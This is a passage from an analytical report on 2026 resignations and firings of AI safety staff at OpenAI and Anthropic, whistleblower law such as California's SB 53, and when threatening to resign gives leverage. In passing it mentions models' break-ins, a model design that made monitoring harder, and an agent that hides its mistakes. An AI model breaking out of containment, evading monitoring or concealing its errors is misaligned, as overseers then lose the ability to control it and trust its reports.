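On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Others had resigned with similar warnings, but this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed, as *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling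 with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) points out. Coxon's resignation therefore strengthened the voice of people who stayed.

*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that after Coxon's announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and promised outside evaluators access from inside the company. Altman matched the commitment on 12 September, four days after the announcement, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September. *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) credits Coxon with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same bill. But Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September.

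Coxon's part in this is hard to isolate because the companies were disclosing new break-ins by their models throughout September, and Amodei may already have been planning his essay. The resignation probably affected how quickly executives responded to the break-ins and how publicly they committed themselves.

Quieter warnings inside OpenAI had apparently failed. According to Lau and colleagues, *The New York Times* reported on 29 September that executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. If so, some staff had identified the kind of weakness that the July attack exposed, but it took the attack to get it fixed.

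David Robinson's resignation became public on 3 October, in an *Atlantic* essay titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had spent three and a half years at the company, helped write its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for twelve major launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). Robinson thought OpenAI's reliance on releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appeared had become too dangerous, and that rushing from one launch to the next left too little time for care.

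Robinson wanted labs to copy nuclear power stations, where layers of backup and slow planning stop one person's mistake from causing a disaster. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing that AI companies don't know how to do this, "but other people do". OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, improving live monitoring and working more with outside testers, and that it paused training or held back models when necessary. It had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra five days earlier, which gave the reply some support. But one cancelled release could not refute Robinson's complaint, because the complaint was about the company's habits.

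The essay is not known to have changed any decision at OpenAI. The company had itself proposed safety cases like those in nuclear power a month before the essay. It was also preparing a new version of the framework Robinson had helped to write, so when he left, it may have lost an experienced critic just when he could have been most useful. Some readers were cynical about his motives. Liu reports an online suggestion that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should have to disclose how many shares they own and have sold.

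### The dismissals at OpenAI

The three people OpenAI dismissed were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a *Journal* report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI's first statement described a pattern of misconduct and a breach of trust but did not identify the information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

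On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni responded in posts on X and in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

| Employee | Work at OpenAI | Reason the employee reports hearing | Employee's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face attack | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing |
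| Balesni | Alignment tests, the same investigation, and talks between companies on keeping models easy to monitor | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property, removed sensitive details and checked with his managers |
| Wang | Managed safety programmes and helped lead work on safety cases | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

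They also denied leaking to *The Information*, which had published an article on 1 September about whether Astra's design made it harder to monitor. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, to stop making models harder to monitor and to set out clearly how staff may work with outsiders.

OpenAI said that all three fired employees had clearly violated its rules on handling information (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It also said that each had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In an internal memo, a research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment.

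Some of the facts are not in dispute. Wang agrees that she opened an email she should not have seen, and Balesni agrees that he shared edited material with outsiders. The two accounts differ mainly on whether the company had authorised what they did. Written rules and message logs could settle much of this, but OpenAI has published neither. It may have good legal reasons to keep an employee's record private. Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, did not think safety researchers should be free to reveal any technical secret. But Liu reports that he argued the kind of information mattered a great deal in judging such a damaging step.

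In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her objections played no part. Sayidali and colleagues point out that people in her position can rarely prove retaliation. But people still at the company cannot rule it out, and may keep quiet to be safe.

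The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR, but in November METR joined OpenAI's pilot of embedded assessments. The letter may have made it harder to drop METR, but Altman had already made the commitment publicly. The pilot's rules on contact with employees partly meet the request for clearer limits, but they do not show whether employees now talk as freely as Korbak did.

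### What the protected channels cover

Anthropic has a formal process for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the 2025 version of the policy, staff could complain anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the board if the complaint concerned the officer. The company also promised not to use non-disparagement terms to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. Anthropic updated its noncompliance and anti-retaliation policy in February 2026, adding more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

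This protects employees who think Anthropic has broken its own rules, but it is less useful to those who think the rules are too weak, especially since that month's rewrite loosened several of them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows complaints about how it is implemented as well as about violations. At both companies, complaints go first to staff or board members.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate it. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made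 the report and inform their directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

The law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Coxon trained models, so he probably would not have qualified. The law also excludes contractors. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Someone who reports a chatbot that flatters users, or an agent that hides its mistakes, would have trouble showing a risk that large.

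The act also does not protect disclosures to newspapers or outside evaluators. Korbak and Balesni investigated the kind of incident the law is about, but a conversation with METR is not a report to the attorney general. If OpenAI dismissed them for such conversations, SB 53 would give them little help unless they had also made a protected report, and their letter does not mention one.

Federal protection is narrower. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to the public, but only from government employees. Private employees are generally protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. A bill introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley in May 2025 would extend the broader standard to AI workers. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this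 time including contractors. Neither proposal was law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August. In early December Congress was still considering several wider AI bills, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

### Whether to leave

The case for staying is that an adviser who leaves loses access to the data and meetings, and the chance to advise on later decisions. When Leike moved to Anthropic, he lost access to OpenAI's models before their launch, and Robinson can no longer edit a safety report before a launch. Also, if the three most worried members of a team of ten resign, the other seven will raise fewer objections, and the lab may be reassured by that. The railway Hirschman described lost its most demanding customers in the same way.

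OpenAI's history provides the best evidence for the opposite view. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft. Altman was back within five days, and hardly any of them had to leave. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered them jobs, and the board could meet their demand at once. But the employees also overruled the directors whose job was to restrain the company, so staff power does not automatically favour caution.

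Whether resignations give a lab a financial reason to delay a release depends largely on how many people leave. Suppose that each departure costs the lab $5 million in recruitment and lost work, and that a delay costs $500 million. Three resignations would cost only $15 million, and more than a hundred people would have to leave before delaying became cheaper. A few people can sometimes do more damage than this suggests, either because nobody else can do their work or because the public listens to them, as it did to Coxon. The 394 OpenAI employees who signed the July letter were numerous enough, but they had not threatened to leave.

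Money also affects how credible a threat to resign is. Dyson thought Blackett could make one because he had a university post to return to. An alignment researcher who has already sold millions of dollars' worth of shares can afford to leave, while one with unsold shares has more to lose. Researchers can also find work at a rival lab, but that helps little if, like Coxon, they think the rivals are behaving just as badly.

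A threat to resign is most useful when an adviser makes it before a decision and ties it to a specific condition, such as finishing a test. Robinson and Leike explained their reasons after leaving, when they had nothing left to bargain with. But a threat can fail, and an adviser who makes one too often will lose the kind of trust that Schonland spent months earning at Montgomery's headquarters.

Alignment staff also have less leverage than most of the employees who backed Altman had. A lab cannot build or run its products without its engineers, but it may release its next model sooner if the people who test for misalignment walk out, unless it needs their results before release.
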